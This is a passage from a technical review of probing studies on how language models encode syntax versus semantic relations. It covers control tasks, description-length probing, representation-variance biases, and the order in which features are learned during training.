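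Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a result. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe relies on it more there. A comparison of syntax with semantics could go wrong in the same way, because some semantic labels depend heavily on the particular word. Wu and colleagues ran no control tasks. Their simplified parser scores pairs of words in much the same bilinear way as the dependency probe in the table, so it may be able to memorize even if it is called linear.

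Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It assigns the control labels according to each hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning, because a probe could score well using position alone.

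Control tasks have also drawn objections. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to the part-of-speech control task is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favors those that memorize poorly, even though knowing a language includes having memorized its words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech, even though another test in the paper had ranked the method as highly selective. Pretrained hidden states may make random labels easier to learn.

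### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this difference in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. Without a probe, sending a label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels.

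Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the total has to include the cost of getting one. In the version that is easier to implement, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block, of t₁ labels, goes at full price. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability under a probe trained on the first i blocks.

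If 100 words each have one of four possible tags, sending the tags without a probe takes 200 bits. Alice sends the first 10 this way, using 20 bits. A probe trained on those 10 gives the right tag a probability of one half, so the next 30 tags take 30 bits. After 40 examples the probability rises to 0.9, and the last 60 tags take about 9 bits. The total is 59 bits, a compression of 3.4. If the tags are instead assigned to words at random, the probe is still guessing after 10 examples, so the next 30 tags take 60 bits. After 40 examples it gives the right tag a probability of one half, so the last 60 tags also take 60 bits. The total is 140 bits, a compression of 1.4. With enough further training the two probes might end up equally accurate, but the second would have needed far more data.

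Voita and Titov's other version directly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, and the two versions gave similar results. A probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code was much shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits against 302). Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

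They then applied the method to the span-labelling tasks of Tenney and colleagues. The table gives code lengths in kilobits for ELMo's first layer and for a version of ELMo with its trained word vectors but random weights above them. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

| Task | Possible labels | Training examples | Trained | Random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase types | 30 | 1,851,590 | 570 | 1,081 | 47% |
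| Syntactic dependencies | 49 | 203,919 | 74 | 106 | 30% |
| Semantic roles | 66 | 598,983 | 212 | 365 | 42% |
| Entity types | 18 | 128,738 | 27 | 35 | 23% |
| Coreference | 2 | 207,830 | 51 | 65 | 22% |
| Relation classification | 19 | 6,851 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 25% |

By this measure, semantic roles are no harder to extract than syntactic dependencies. Dependency labels compress by a factor of 15.1, to about 0.37 bits per label, and role labels by a factor of 16.7, to about 0.36 bits. Pretraining the upper layers also shortens the code by a larger proportion for roles than for dependencies.

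The datasets account for some of the apparently large deficit in semantics, where coreference and relation classification compress by factors of only 4.0 and 3.2. A coreference label has two possible values and takes at most one bit to encode, which leaves little to compress. Relation classification has under 7,000 examples over which to spread the overhead of training a probe. The savings in the last column are a fairer measure because they compare two models on the same task, and they are still lower for these two semantic tasks than for both syntactic ones.

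On this evidence, semantics as a whole is not harder to probe than syntax. Probes do well on semantic roles and worse on coreference, entity types and relations. The result for roles doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because Voita and Titov's probe is given the predicate and its argument and only has to classify the role, while Wu and colleagues' probe first has to find the pair.

### Why hidden states can't contain less than the sentence

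Pimentel and colleagues make a more radical objection. If probing is supposed to measure how much information hidden states carry about a linguistic label, then the natural quantity is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label and R is the hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known.

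A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that no computation can add information about T to its input. BERT's hidden states therefore cannot contain more information about a sentence's structure than the sentence does. Nor do they contain less, under a mild assumption. If no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, which is almost certain for vectors of real numbers, then the hidden states determine the sentence. One could in principle reconstruct the text from them and parse that. Hence

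I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

where S is the sentence. The equation holds whether T is a syntactic label or a semantic one. It even holds for a network with random weights, as long as the vectors stay distinct. An encrypted letter likewise contains as much information as the original, but is much harder to read.

A low probing score therefore shows only that this probe, with this training data, failed to extract information about agents and patients, which the representation may still contain. Replacing H(T | R) in the formula with the number of bits that a probe needs gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers measuring information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. In this view, there is no difference between a probe that learned the task and a representation that encodes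 it.

Their experiments show how much a probe's result depends on the baseline it is compared with. For English dependency labels, the entropy H(T) is 4.48 bits. A deep probe extracts 4.03 of those bits from the hidden states of multilingual BERT and 3.48 from fastText's context-free vectors. Context thus contributes 0.55 bits, or 12% of H(T), the largest gain over fastText among the eleven languages tested. On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven, and in Finnish it did 2% worse. BERT's hidden state determines the word, so in theory it contains at least as much information as the fastText vector, but the probe could not learn from a finite dataset how to recover everything fastText supplies directly.

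The argument rules out explaining the gap by an absence of semantic information in the hidden states. The information may still be harder to extract, which is what Wu and colleagues mean when they write that pretraining does not bring semantics to the surface. Pimentel and colleagues accept that most researchers probably have ease of extraction in mind, and they ask for a rigorous definition of it. Description length is one candidate. But ease of extraction always depends on the probe and the amount of data, so a claim that syntax is easier to extract needs to specify both.

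### Different rules for trees and graphs

Wu and colleagues decoded syntax with a tree algorithm, Chu-Liu-Edmonds, and DM greedily, one link at a time. That difference favours syntax.

The tree algorithm can correct mistakes. Suppose a probe scores the possible heads in "Mary often sings" as follows:

- For "Mary": "sings" 5, "often" 2, root of the sentence 1
- For "often": "sings" 4, "Mary" 1, root 0
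- For "sings": "Mary" 4, root 3, "often" 1

If every word takes its best head, "Mary" attaches to "sings" and "sings" to "Mary". This is a loop, and the sentence has no root. The algorithm has to choose a tree, and the best one makes "sings" the root with both other words attached to it, for a total of 3 + 5 + 4 = 12. Requiring a tree therefore corrects the one wrong link of the three, whereas an error of this kind would remain in a DM graph.

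A tree also fixes the number of links in advance, since every word gets exactly one head. For a sentence of 23 words, a syntactic probe makes 23 choices, each with one right answer. A DM probe must classify 506 ordered pairs of words, nearly all of which have no link. It can miss a link without putting another in its place, or add a false one, and F1 penalizes both errors.

Wu and colleagues did not report a score for syntax with greedy decoding, so the size of the algorithm's effect on their results is unknown. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that the algorithm is not the main factor. Their bilinear probe chose each word's head separately, with nothing to prevent loops, and still got 89% of heads right. That figure ignores labels and comes from a different model, so it isn't comparable with Wu and colleagues' syntactic score, but it shows that a simple probe can score well on syntax without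 the algorithm. The rule of one head per word probably matters more, since Hewitt and Liang's probe also followed it and DM has no equivalent.

Labels seem to explain little of the gap. DM has only slightly more of them than English dependency datasets, which have about 50. Wu and colleagues also counted the sentences in which every link was right regardless of its label. With RoBERTa-base, the ceiling model got 63.3% of sentences right for syntax and the probe got 17.0%. For DM, the figures were 52.6% and 3.8%. The probe therefore scored 73% lower than the ceiling model on syntax and 93% lower on DM, almost the same shortfalls as when labels count. So most of the difficulty with DM seems to be in finding the links. DM also had about 15% fewer training sentences, but that difference is too small to matter much.

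The training settings are harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues trained the probes and the ceiling models at the same learning rate, 0.00002, for ten passes through the data. A rate that low is normal for finetuning, where large steps could damage the pretrained weights. Training a probe on frozen hidden states leaves those weights unchanged, so the rate can be higher, and Voita and Titov used one fifty times higher. If Wu and colleagues' probes had not finished learning, both scores are too low, and the score for the harder task may be further off. Undertraining might also help explain why RoBERTa-large did worse than the smaller version.

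### Scores for whole sentences

The gap looks largest when a sentence counts as correct only if every link is, partly because errors on individual links compound. If a probe gets each link right independently with probability p, it gets all m links of a sentence right with probability pᵐ. With 20 links, 95% accuracy per link gives 36% of sentences fully correct and 90% accuracy gives 12%, so a 5-point difference per link becomes a 24-point difference per sentence.

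The assumption that errors on different words are independent is badly wrong, though. RoBERTa-base's probe labels and attaches 81.7% of words correctly, and the syntactic test set averages about 23.5 tokens per sentence (56,684 tokens in 2,416 sentences). If errors were independent, the probe would get 0.817 to the power of 23.5, or 0.9%, of sentences entirely right. It got 13.9% entirely right, about sixteen times as many.

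One reason is that sentences differ in length. If half the sentences had 10 words and half had 37, the average would still be 23.5, but the expected share of perfect sentences would be 6.7%, almost all of them short. Errors also cluster in some sentences, which leaves more sentences with none. An unusual construction can produce several wrong links at once, and in a tree one wrong attachment often forces another.

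The observed figures are roughly what we would expect if each sentence had ten independent links. For syntax, 0.817¹⁰ is 13%, close to the observed 13.9%. For DM, if we treat the F1 of 70.7 as accuracy per link, 0.707¹⁰ is 3.1%, which matches the share of DM graphs that the probe got right. The gap between 13.9% and 3.1% is therefore about what we would expect from the link scores, so it isn't additional evidence that semantics is harder to extract.

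### How much of the syntactic score is syntax

The gap would also look wider than it is if syntactic probes scored well partly by using meaning, which helps with parsing in ordinary text. For example, a probe that has learned that "eat" and "strawberry" tend to be linked can link them without any representation of the grammar.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with nonsense words. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank's test sentences with invented words that had the same grammatical endings, as in "I povicated your briticists very much", so the correct trees stayed the same. They trained two probes on normal text, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on both the original and the altered sentences.

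The parser-like alternative to the structural probe, which is trained to predict the correct tree rather than the distances between words, lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS across the three models. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that had only word vectors and positions.

The measure for the structural probe itself was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree. A baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree shape for the sentence's length does well on this measure. BERT's lead over this baseline fell 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation was 0.580, below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to its neighbour.

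Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes had never seen nonsense words in training, so the problem may be in the probes, and a fairer test would train them on nonsense as well. The results do show that these probes use meaning to predict syntax, so comparing a "syntactic" score with a "semantic" one partly means comparing two mixtures of syntax and meaning. Diego-Simón and colleagues' finding that word predictability hardly matters is compatible with this, because an unexpected word in real text still has a meaning that the probe can use.

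Ordinary text also favours probes because most of its syntactic links are short. The probes that Diego-Simón and colleagues tested learned from an English web treebank in which links between adjacent words predominate. To separate distance from other factors, the researchers generated 80,000 sentences in three patterns with up to three levels of nesting:

- With prepositional phrases, as in "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves", where other nouns separate the subject from its verb.
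- With clauses in the middle, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves".
- With clauses at the end, as in "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves".

When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to the nearer noun as well as to the subject, and they produced more wrong parses than right ones. They did worse when the two nouns agreed in number, so that either could have been the subject, and worse still when the verb had the wrong form. BERT, which uses the context on both sides of a word, was less affected.

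In the sentences with clauses in the middle, accuracy was higher for the more deeply nested verbs because they are closer to their subjects, and this distance mattered more than depth. In natural text, accuracy fell with depth. The probes did much better than raw hidden states overall, but no better by ten levels down. An average score on such text therefore makes the probes look more reliable than they are.

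This bias may also put DM at a disadvantage. DM leaves out many small grammatical words, so its links often span more words. In the sentence about the technique and the crops, DM links "technique" to "apply", five words later. The Stanford tree links it to "impossible", three words later, and the CoNLL tree links it to the next word, "is". A probe that prefers neighbouring words would do worse on the DM link than on the CoNLL one. Wu and colleagues did not break their scores down by distance, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it could be substantial given how much accuracy Diego-Simón and colleagues' probes lost over a distance of three words.

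### The choice of formalism

There are several competing ways to annotate who did what to whom, and they differ in how closely they follow grammar. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared three of them on the same English text, about 11,300 sentences with 23,900 labelled arguments:

- PropBank numbers the participants of each verb. The first two numbers correspond roughly to agent and patient, and the rest depend on the verb. It is the closest of the three to syntax, and the data had 5 labels.
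- VerbNet uses general roles that many verbs share, such as Experiencer and Instrument, with 23 labels.
- FrameNet defines roles for each type of situation, such as Buyer, Seller and Money for a purchase, with 189 labels.

A probing study could use any of the three as its "semantic roles". But a probe would have on average about 4,800 examples per label for PropBank and 126 for FrameNet, and it would need much more information about the verb's meaning for FrameNet. Kuznetsov and Gurevych found that the choice affects which layers of multilingual BERT a probe draws on, in ways that make linguistic sense. Tenney and colleagues' good results for core roles, and Voita and Titov's, both come from PropBank-style annotation, the scheme in which one would expect semantics to behave most like syntax.

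The design of the task can matter as much as the scheme. Tenney and colleagues found that BERT's context adds little on proto-roles, such as whether a participant acts on purpose. Kuznetsov and Gurevych made each property a separate task, used a smaller probe to predict a rating on a scale, and report that the properties can be extracted from BERT. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns the gain from context and the second whether extraction works. But the first result doesn't show that BERT lacks the information.

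Classification also affects the related claim that models process syntax in lower layers and semantics in higher ones. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reports that parts of speech come first in BERT, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. This order would fit the idea that meaning is more abstract and takes more computation. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) test the claim statistically in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*

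Niu and colleagues first re-examined an earlier study with ten tasks, classed as surface, syntactic or semantic. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, to compare each task's class with the layer where probes did best. The correlation was 0.596, but fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. So the best layer differs between surface tasks and the rest, but hardly differs between syntactic and semantic tasks. The differences in performance between layers can also be tiny. For predicting tense, a middle layer and a high one were only 0.3 points apart. The study also classed predicting tense and predicting whether the subject is singular or plural as semantic tasks, though Niu and colleagues acknowledge that both are arguably grammatical.

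Support for the 2019 claim depended on the statistic used. One summary of the layers had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected order, and another had a correlation of 0.32, which was not significant. The most semantic tasks were spread so evenly across the layers that their average position means little. Niu and colleagues call the claim inconclusive at best. The data fit equally well with syntactic and semantic information both being present throughout the network, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

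### What a ceiling can and can't correct

Wu and colleagues' comparison with a ceiling model answers some of these objections. Inconsistent annotation or an unwieldy label set would also have lowered the ceiling model's score on DM, which came within a point of its score on syntax. These factors therefore can't account for much of the difference between the probe's shortfalls of 14% on syntax and 25% on DM. The difference also doesn't depend on expressing the shortfalls as percentages of the ceiling, since the probe makes 3.8 times as many errors as the ceiling model on syntax and 5.1 times as many on DM.

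Comparing a probe with its ceiling doesn't cancel the effect of the decoding rules, even though both use the same rules. The tree algorithm can only repair mistakes, so it helps a syntax probe with noisy scores more than a ceiling model that is already 95% right. This narrows the syntactic shortfall, while DM probes get no such help. The preference for nearby words has a similar effect if finetuning teaches the ceiling model to handle the long links that the probe misses.

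Probe scores need to be compared with a lower baseline as well as a ceiling, and Wu and colleagues ran no probes on an untrained network. Scores from such a network can be high. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a bilinear probe found 89.7% of dependency heads from ELMo's first layer and 79.9% from a version whose contextual layers were untrained.

Measuring the missing floors, the scores a probe gets on an untrained network, could change the result. Griffiths and Musolesi's formula for semantic roles subtracts the floor from both the probe's score and the ceiling, then divides the first difference by the second. If the floor for Wu and colleagues' probe were 50 on syntax, pretraining would have supplied 70% of the attainable improvement. If the floor for DM were also 50, the figure for DM would be 47%, and the gap would be wider than it looks. If the floor for DM were 15, the figure would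 be 70%, and there would be no gap. A lower floor for DM is plausible, because its links depend less on word order and a probe gets no help from the rules of a tree, but only an experiment can show how much lower. Decoding both formats greedily and comparing links of the same length would take little more work and would remove two further differences between the tests.

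## The view that simple features take up more of the representation

A model could compute a relation reliably even if that relation has only a small effect on its hidden states. Each hidden state combines many properties, and training doesn't force them all to affect its values equally. If syntax changes hidden states a lot and agent and patient roles change them only slightly, methods that look for large differences will find syntax and may miss the roles, even if the model never confuses who did what to whom.

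### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, produced this situation in small networks. Their simplest network receives a list of zeros and ones and must output two answers. The easy answer is a copy of one input. The hard answer is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise (their sum modulo 2). Knowing only three of those four inputs doesn't help predict it. The remaining inputs are noise.

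The two features are statistically independent and each has its own output, so they matter equally to the task. With enough training, the network gets both right on held-out inputs. The researchers then examined its last hidden layer, a vector of 64 numbers from which a linear map computes the answers. They measured each feature's representation variance, the share of the variation in these vectors that the feature's value accounts for:

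R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − h(x)‖² / E‖h(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the feature's value for input x, h(x) is the hidden state minus the average hidden state, and E is the average over inputs. W is the linear map that best predicts the hidden state from the feature. A probe instead predicts the feature from the hidden state.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature and the second 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of it and the hard feature for 10%. A linear probe can still recover both features perfectly from the signs.

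The follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the trained network and the hard one for about 5%. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance it accounted for kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When the researchers kept only the directions in which the hidden states varied most, two were enough for perfect answers on the easy feature. With fewer than four, answers on the hard feature stayed at chance.

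The network still used the hard feature's faint signal. Shifting the hidden states along that feature's direction flipped the hard answers without changing the easy ones. Flipping the hard answers also took a smaller shift than flipping the easy ones.

### Why the hard feature gets less

Easy features take up more of the representation partly because networks learn them first. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature before introducing the other, to separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty. When the hard feature came first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the representation's variance. Introducing the easy feature first changed little, since networks already learn it first.

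Hard features can also be encoded in more ways than simple ones. One example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. A network can compute it from two hidden units that represent "X or Y" and "X and Y", or from two that represent "only X" and "only Y".

| X | Y | XOR | X or Y | X and Y | only X | only Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
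| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting "X and Y" from "X or Y" gives XOR, and so does adding "only X" and "only Y". The first pair of units cannot distinguish X alone from Y alone, and the second pair cannot distinguish neither input from both, so no function converts either encoding into the other. If the four input combinations are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either pair, even though the units do nothing except compute it. By contrast, an input explains all the variance in a unit that copies it.

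To include variance that the hard answer doesn't capture, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the hidden states from the full pattern of the four relevant inputs instead of from the hard answer alone. This made little difference to the gap between the simple and hard features when the network had learned both together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared and in some cases slightly reversed. The bias therefore seems to come from the combination of learning order and the variety of encodings.

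Rare features also explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues compared features present in 10% and 50% of the data and suggest that the common ones receive more updates and are learned earlier. Part of the difference follows from frequency alone, because a feature present in a fraction p of cases has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.09 for p = 0.1. If both features move the hidden state equally far when present, the rare one explains about a third as much variance. A relation that involves few words could therefore explain little variance even if the model represents it clearly wherever it occurs.

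The bias is not universal. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, some common optimizers produced models in which the hard feature took up more of the representation, but only once training had fully converged.

### Versions closer to language

The same researchers trained small encoder-decoder transformers on letter strings, balanced brackets and English sentences from a simple grammar. In these models, one part reads the input and another writes the answers. On the letter strings, simpler features again explained more variance just before the output, as did features the model had to report earlier.

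On the brackets, the feature with the most variance just before the output was the type of the first bracket, which doesn't depend on how the brackets are nested. At the end of the encoder, it was the maximum nesting depth, a structural property that is harder to compute.

The English sentences came in two constructions, one with nested dependencies between nouns and verbs and one with successive dependencies. The models had to report the construction, the tense, whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative, and which nouns filled which positions. The construction dominated the representation at the end of the encoder, which fits the idea that syntax takes up more of the representation. Just before the output, the identities of the nouns dominated instead, and whether a noun was singular or plural took up much less of it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible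 answers matters, because each answer has its own output unit. The models also learned from labels for each sentence, including its construction, whereas a language model only learns to predict words.

An experiment with images isolates relations more cleanly. Each image had three objects, and the network answered questions with two possible answers about the colour, texture and shape of one object and whether the other two matched in each respect. Single properties explained more variance than relations at the last layer that processes the image spatially, but the difference had mostly disappeared one stage later, just before the output.

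### From faint signals to low probe scores

This doesn't directly explain why a linear probe would fail. In the experiment with the easy and hard features, the network's output layer is a linear map from the last hidden layer, and the network's answers are almost always right. A linear probe with enough training data could learn the same map. It could therefore score perfectly on a feature that takes up only 5% of the representation, so the result doesn't by itself predict the 25% shortfall that Wu and colleagues found for DM.

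Noise can lower a probe's score on a feature with a weak signal. In the example with 3 and 1, if each number also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, a probe that looks at the signs gets the easy feature wrong about 0.1% of the time and the hard one about 16% of the time. Giving the second number more weight doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise equally. In a language model, other features can act as noise if they affect the hidden state along the same direction.

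Small training sets make this worse, because a probe can more easily fit chance variation in strong features instead of the property it should predict. This may have affected relation classification, which had a small dataset, but it is less likely to explain the result for DM, where the probe had far more examples.

Short training is a more plausible problem for DM. With a squared-error loss, plain gradient descent learns along each direction at a speed proportional to the variance in that direction, so in the example it learns the hard feature nine times more slowly. Wu and colleagues' probes had a low learning rate, so they may have stopped training before making full use of low-variance directions. Many optimizers adjust the step size for each weight, which can reduce the difference in speed, so its size here is hard to guess.

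A probe may also rely on a strong feature when a weak one would work as well. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. In ordinary text, the grammatical subject is usually the agent. A probe for agents might therefore learn to detect subjects and fail on "John was pushed by Mary", even if the hidden states also encoded Mary as the agent.

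The result matters most for similarity measures, which have no trained weights to amplify a faint signal. One common method compares two networks by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, two networks that both computed sums modulo 2 could look less similar to each other than to a network that only copied inputs. Denning and colleagues found that similarity between sentence representations follows syntax and not agent and patient roles. One would expect this if the roles were present but faint, so the finding is weaker evidence that they are absent.

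In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the features easiest to detect and overlook others that matter as much. Changing the hidden states and observing the model's behaviour is a stronger test, but researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to change. An extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system can therefore compute with information that no simple method could read. Such calculations are generally too slow for practical use, which may be one reason learned representations tend to be more readable. Lampinen and colleagues still consider representation analysis useful, because systems do use the strong features, but they doubt that it can easily give a complete account of a system.

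*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) found that syntax and meaning both have a substantial linear component in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers got a syntactic vector by averaging the representations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and a semantic vector by averaging those of a sentence's translations into six languages. Removing the syntactic component from a sentence's representation made it much less similar to those of sentences with the same structure, and removing the semantic component made it much less similar to those of its paraphrases. Similarity between sentences with the same structure was high in every layer when the researchers kept word order, while similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones.

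Syntax is therefore prominent in more of the network, though meaning is also clearly present. But "meaning" here is whatever a sentence shares with its translations, including its topic, and a model could match paraphrases without representing who did what to whom. The direct test would be to measure how much of the variance in the same hidden states is explained by syntactic dependencies and by DM links, then check whether those amounts predict how far a probe falls short on each.

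### When syntax and meaning become decodable

The order in which a model learns features affects how much of the representation's variance each one takes up, so the view would gain support if models learned syntax before relations of meaning during pretraining. Researchers can check this by probing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, pretrained RoBERTa again and probed 62 checkpoints. The linguistic probes made 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to get that far, and the model never learned many of the reasoning tasks. But the linguistic probes mostly tested syntax, so these results contrast grammar with knowledge of the world. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), which also studies RoBERTa, includes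 semantic roles. Probes for parts of speech, dependencies and phrase structure reached their best scores early, while those for named entities and semantic roles kept improving.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, followed nine tasks through 2 million training steps of BERT models with five random starting points. Most scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then diverged:

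| Property | Progress of the probe's score |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | close to final by about step 10,000 |
| Topic of the text | close to final by about step 10,000 |
| Syntactic dependencies | close to final by about step 100,000 |
| Coreference | close to final by about step 100,000 |
| Named entities | still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment | second rise after step 100,000 |
| Inference between sentences | second rise after step 100,000 |

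This order doesn't clearly separate syntax from semantics. Topic is a matter of meaning, but individual words reveal much of it, and probes can detect it as early as they detect parts of speech. Dependencies take about as long to become detectable as coreference. Among the dependencies, scores for links to function words levelled off early, while those for links between clauses levelled off late. The model seems to learn local patterns in common words first, then longer-range structure and knowledge about particular people and organizations. Description length, which measures probing effort, kept improving for several tasks after the scores had levelled off.

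Later work on GPT-style models finds even less of a delay. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) analysed 50 training runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Probes for syntax and for meaning both improved mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 143,000. The two differed more in how they changed with model size. For syntactic tasks, the final description length relative to an untrained model's was similar at all sizes. For semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, it was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models with over 100 million parameters. However, these semantic tasks label words or texts and do not require a probe to find a relation. Coreference, which does link expressions, followed the syntactic pattern.

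Studies using other methods also find that models progress from simple to complex during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that early checkpoints mostly contain detectors for specific tokens, while later ones contain more abstract grammatical features. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that skills emerge in a similar order across model families, with simple skills appearing before the composite ones that depend on them.

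The clearest separation of form from meaning comes from a behavioural test in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which covers expressions such as "let alone" and "much less". The sentence "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. A model that has learned this implication should favour a follow-up sentence with "easier" over one with "harder" by a wider margin than it does after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one". The comparison with "or" controls for what the model has already learned about rocks.

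Pythia-12b learned where these expressions can occur long before it learned what they imply. Models trained on about as much text as a person encounters learned their form but failed every test of meaning. Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that the tests of form and meaning also differ in other ways, so part of the delay in learning meaning may come from the tests.

### Next-word prediction as a cause

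Word prediction could produce this order because local grammar helps predict almost every word, while many relations help only occasionally. In "Mary pushed John, so he fell", grammar narrows the options for each word, for instance by making a verb likely after "Mary", but who pushed whom matters mainly at "he". Suppose that in a 20-word passage grammar removes one bit of uncertainty per word, and knowing the roles removes two bits at a single word. Grammar then reduces the total loss by 20 bits and the roles reduce it by 2, so learning grammar lowers the loss far more early in training.

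Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, turn this intuition into a theory of training. They assume that the loss is much more sensitive to the parameters for frequent local patterns than to those for sparse, distant dependencies. Near a minimum of the loss, and if both sets of parameters are about equally far from their best values, the ratio of the two parts of the gradient is approximately

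‖g_local‖ / ‖g_distant‖ ≈ (λ_local / λ_distant) × √(m_local / m_distant)

where λ is the curvature of the loss along each set of directions and m is the number of directions. A large ratio means that each update mostly improves local patterns.

Attention can add to the delay. An attention head gives each available token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The learning signal for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight. If a head gives most of its weight to a punctuation mark whose score is 5 higher than the relevant word's, the word gets a weight of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so its learning signal is weak. Learning stalls until the gap between the two scores narrows.

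Zhao and Du observed this in a small transformer trained on artificial computer code. In this code, the "syntax" was symbols such as "=" and ";", and the "semantics" was the links between variables and their values. Gradients for the variables stayed small while the loss was still high, then rose sharply as the model shifted its attention from the symbols to the variables.

The theory predicts a difference between frequent local patterns and rare distant ones, which only partly matches the distinction between syntax and meaning that probing studies draw. A subject separated from its verb by a long clause is a syntactic dependency, but it would count as sparse and distant in this theory, while "Mary pushed John" expresses its semantic roles within three words. The checkpoint studies fit the prediction fairly well, since links between clauses became decodable late. They fit the theory's sudden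 transition less well, since BERT's probing scores for dependencies and coreference rose steeply and then climbed slowly for another 90,000 steps.

A delay in learning may also be temporary. BERT's probing scores for dependencies and coreference were close to final by step 100,000, with 95% of training still to come. Late learning can explain a gap in the finished model only if its effect lasts, as it did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, where changing the order of learning reduced the difference in variance but did not eliminate it.

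If prediction pressure is the cause, models should learn a semantic relation early and well when it often helps to predict nearby words. Antonymy fits this prediction, since opposites often occur together and models handled antonymy best of the relations in Cao and colleagues' comparison. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that Pythia-12b learned the meaning of "let alone" earlier than that of similar expressions because "let alone" is the most frequent and least ambiguous of them. Both cases are correlations. A controlled test would be to train models on texts that differ only in how often a relation helps to predict the next word, then compare how well a probe recovers that relation.

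## The view that relations are encoded in a form simple probes miss

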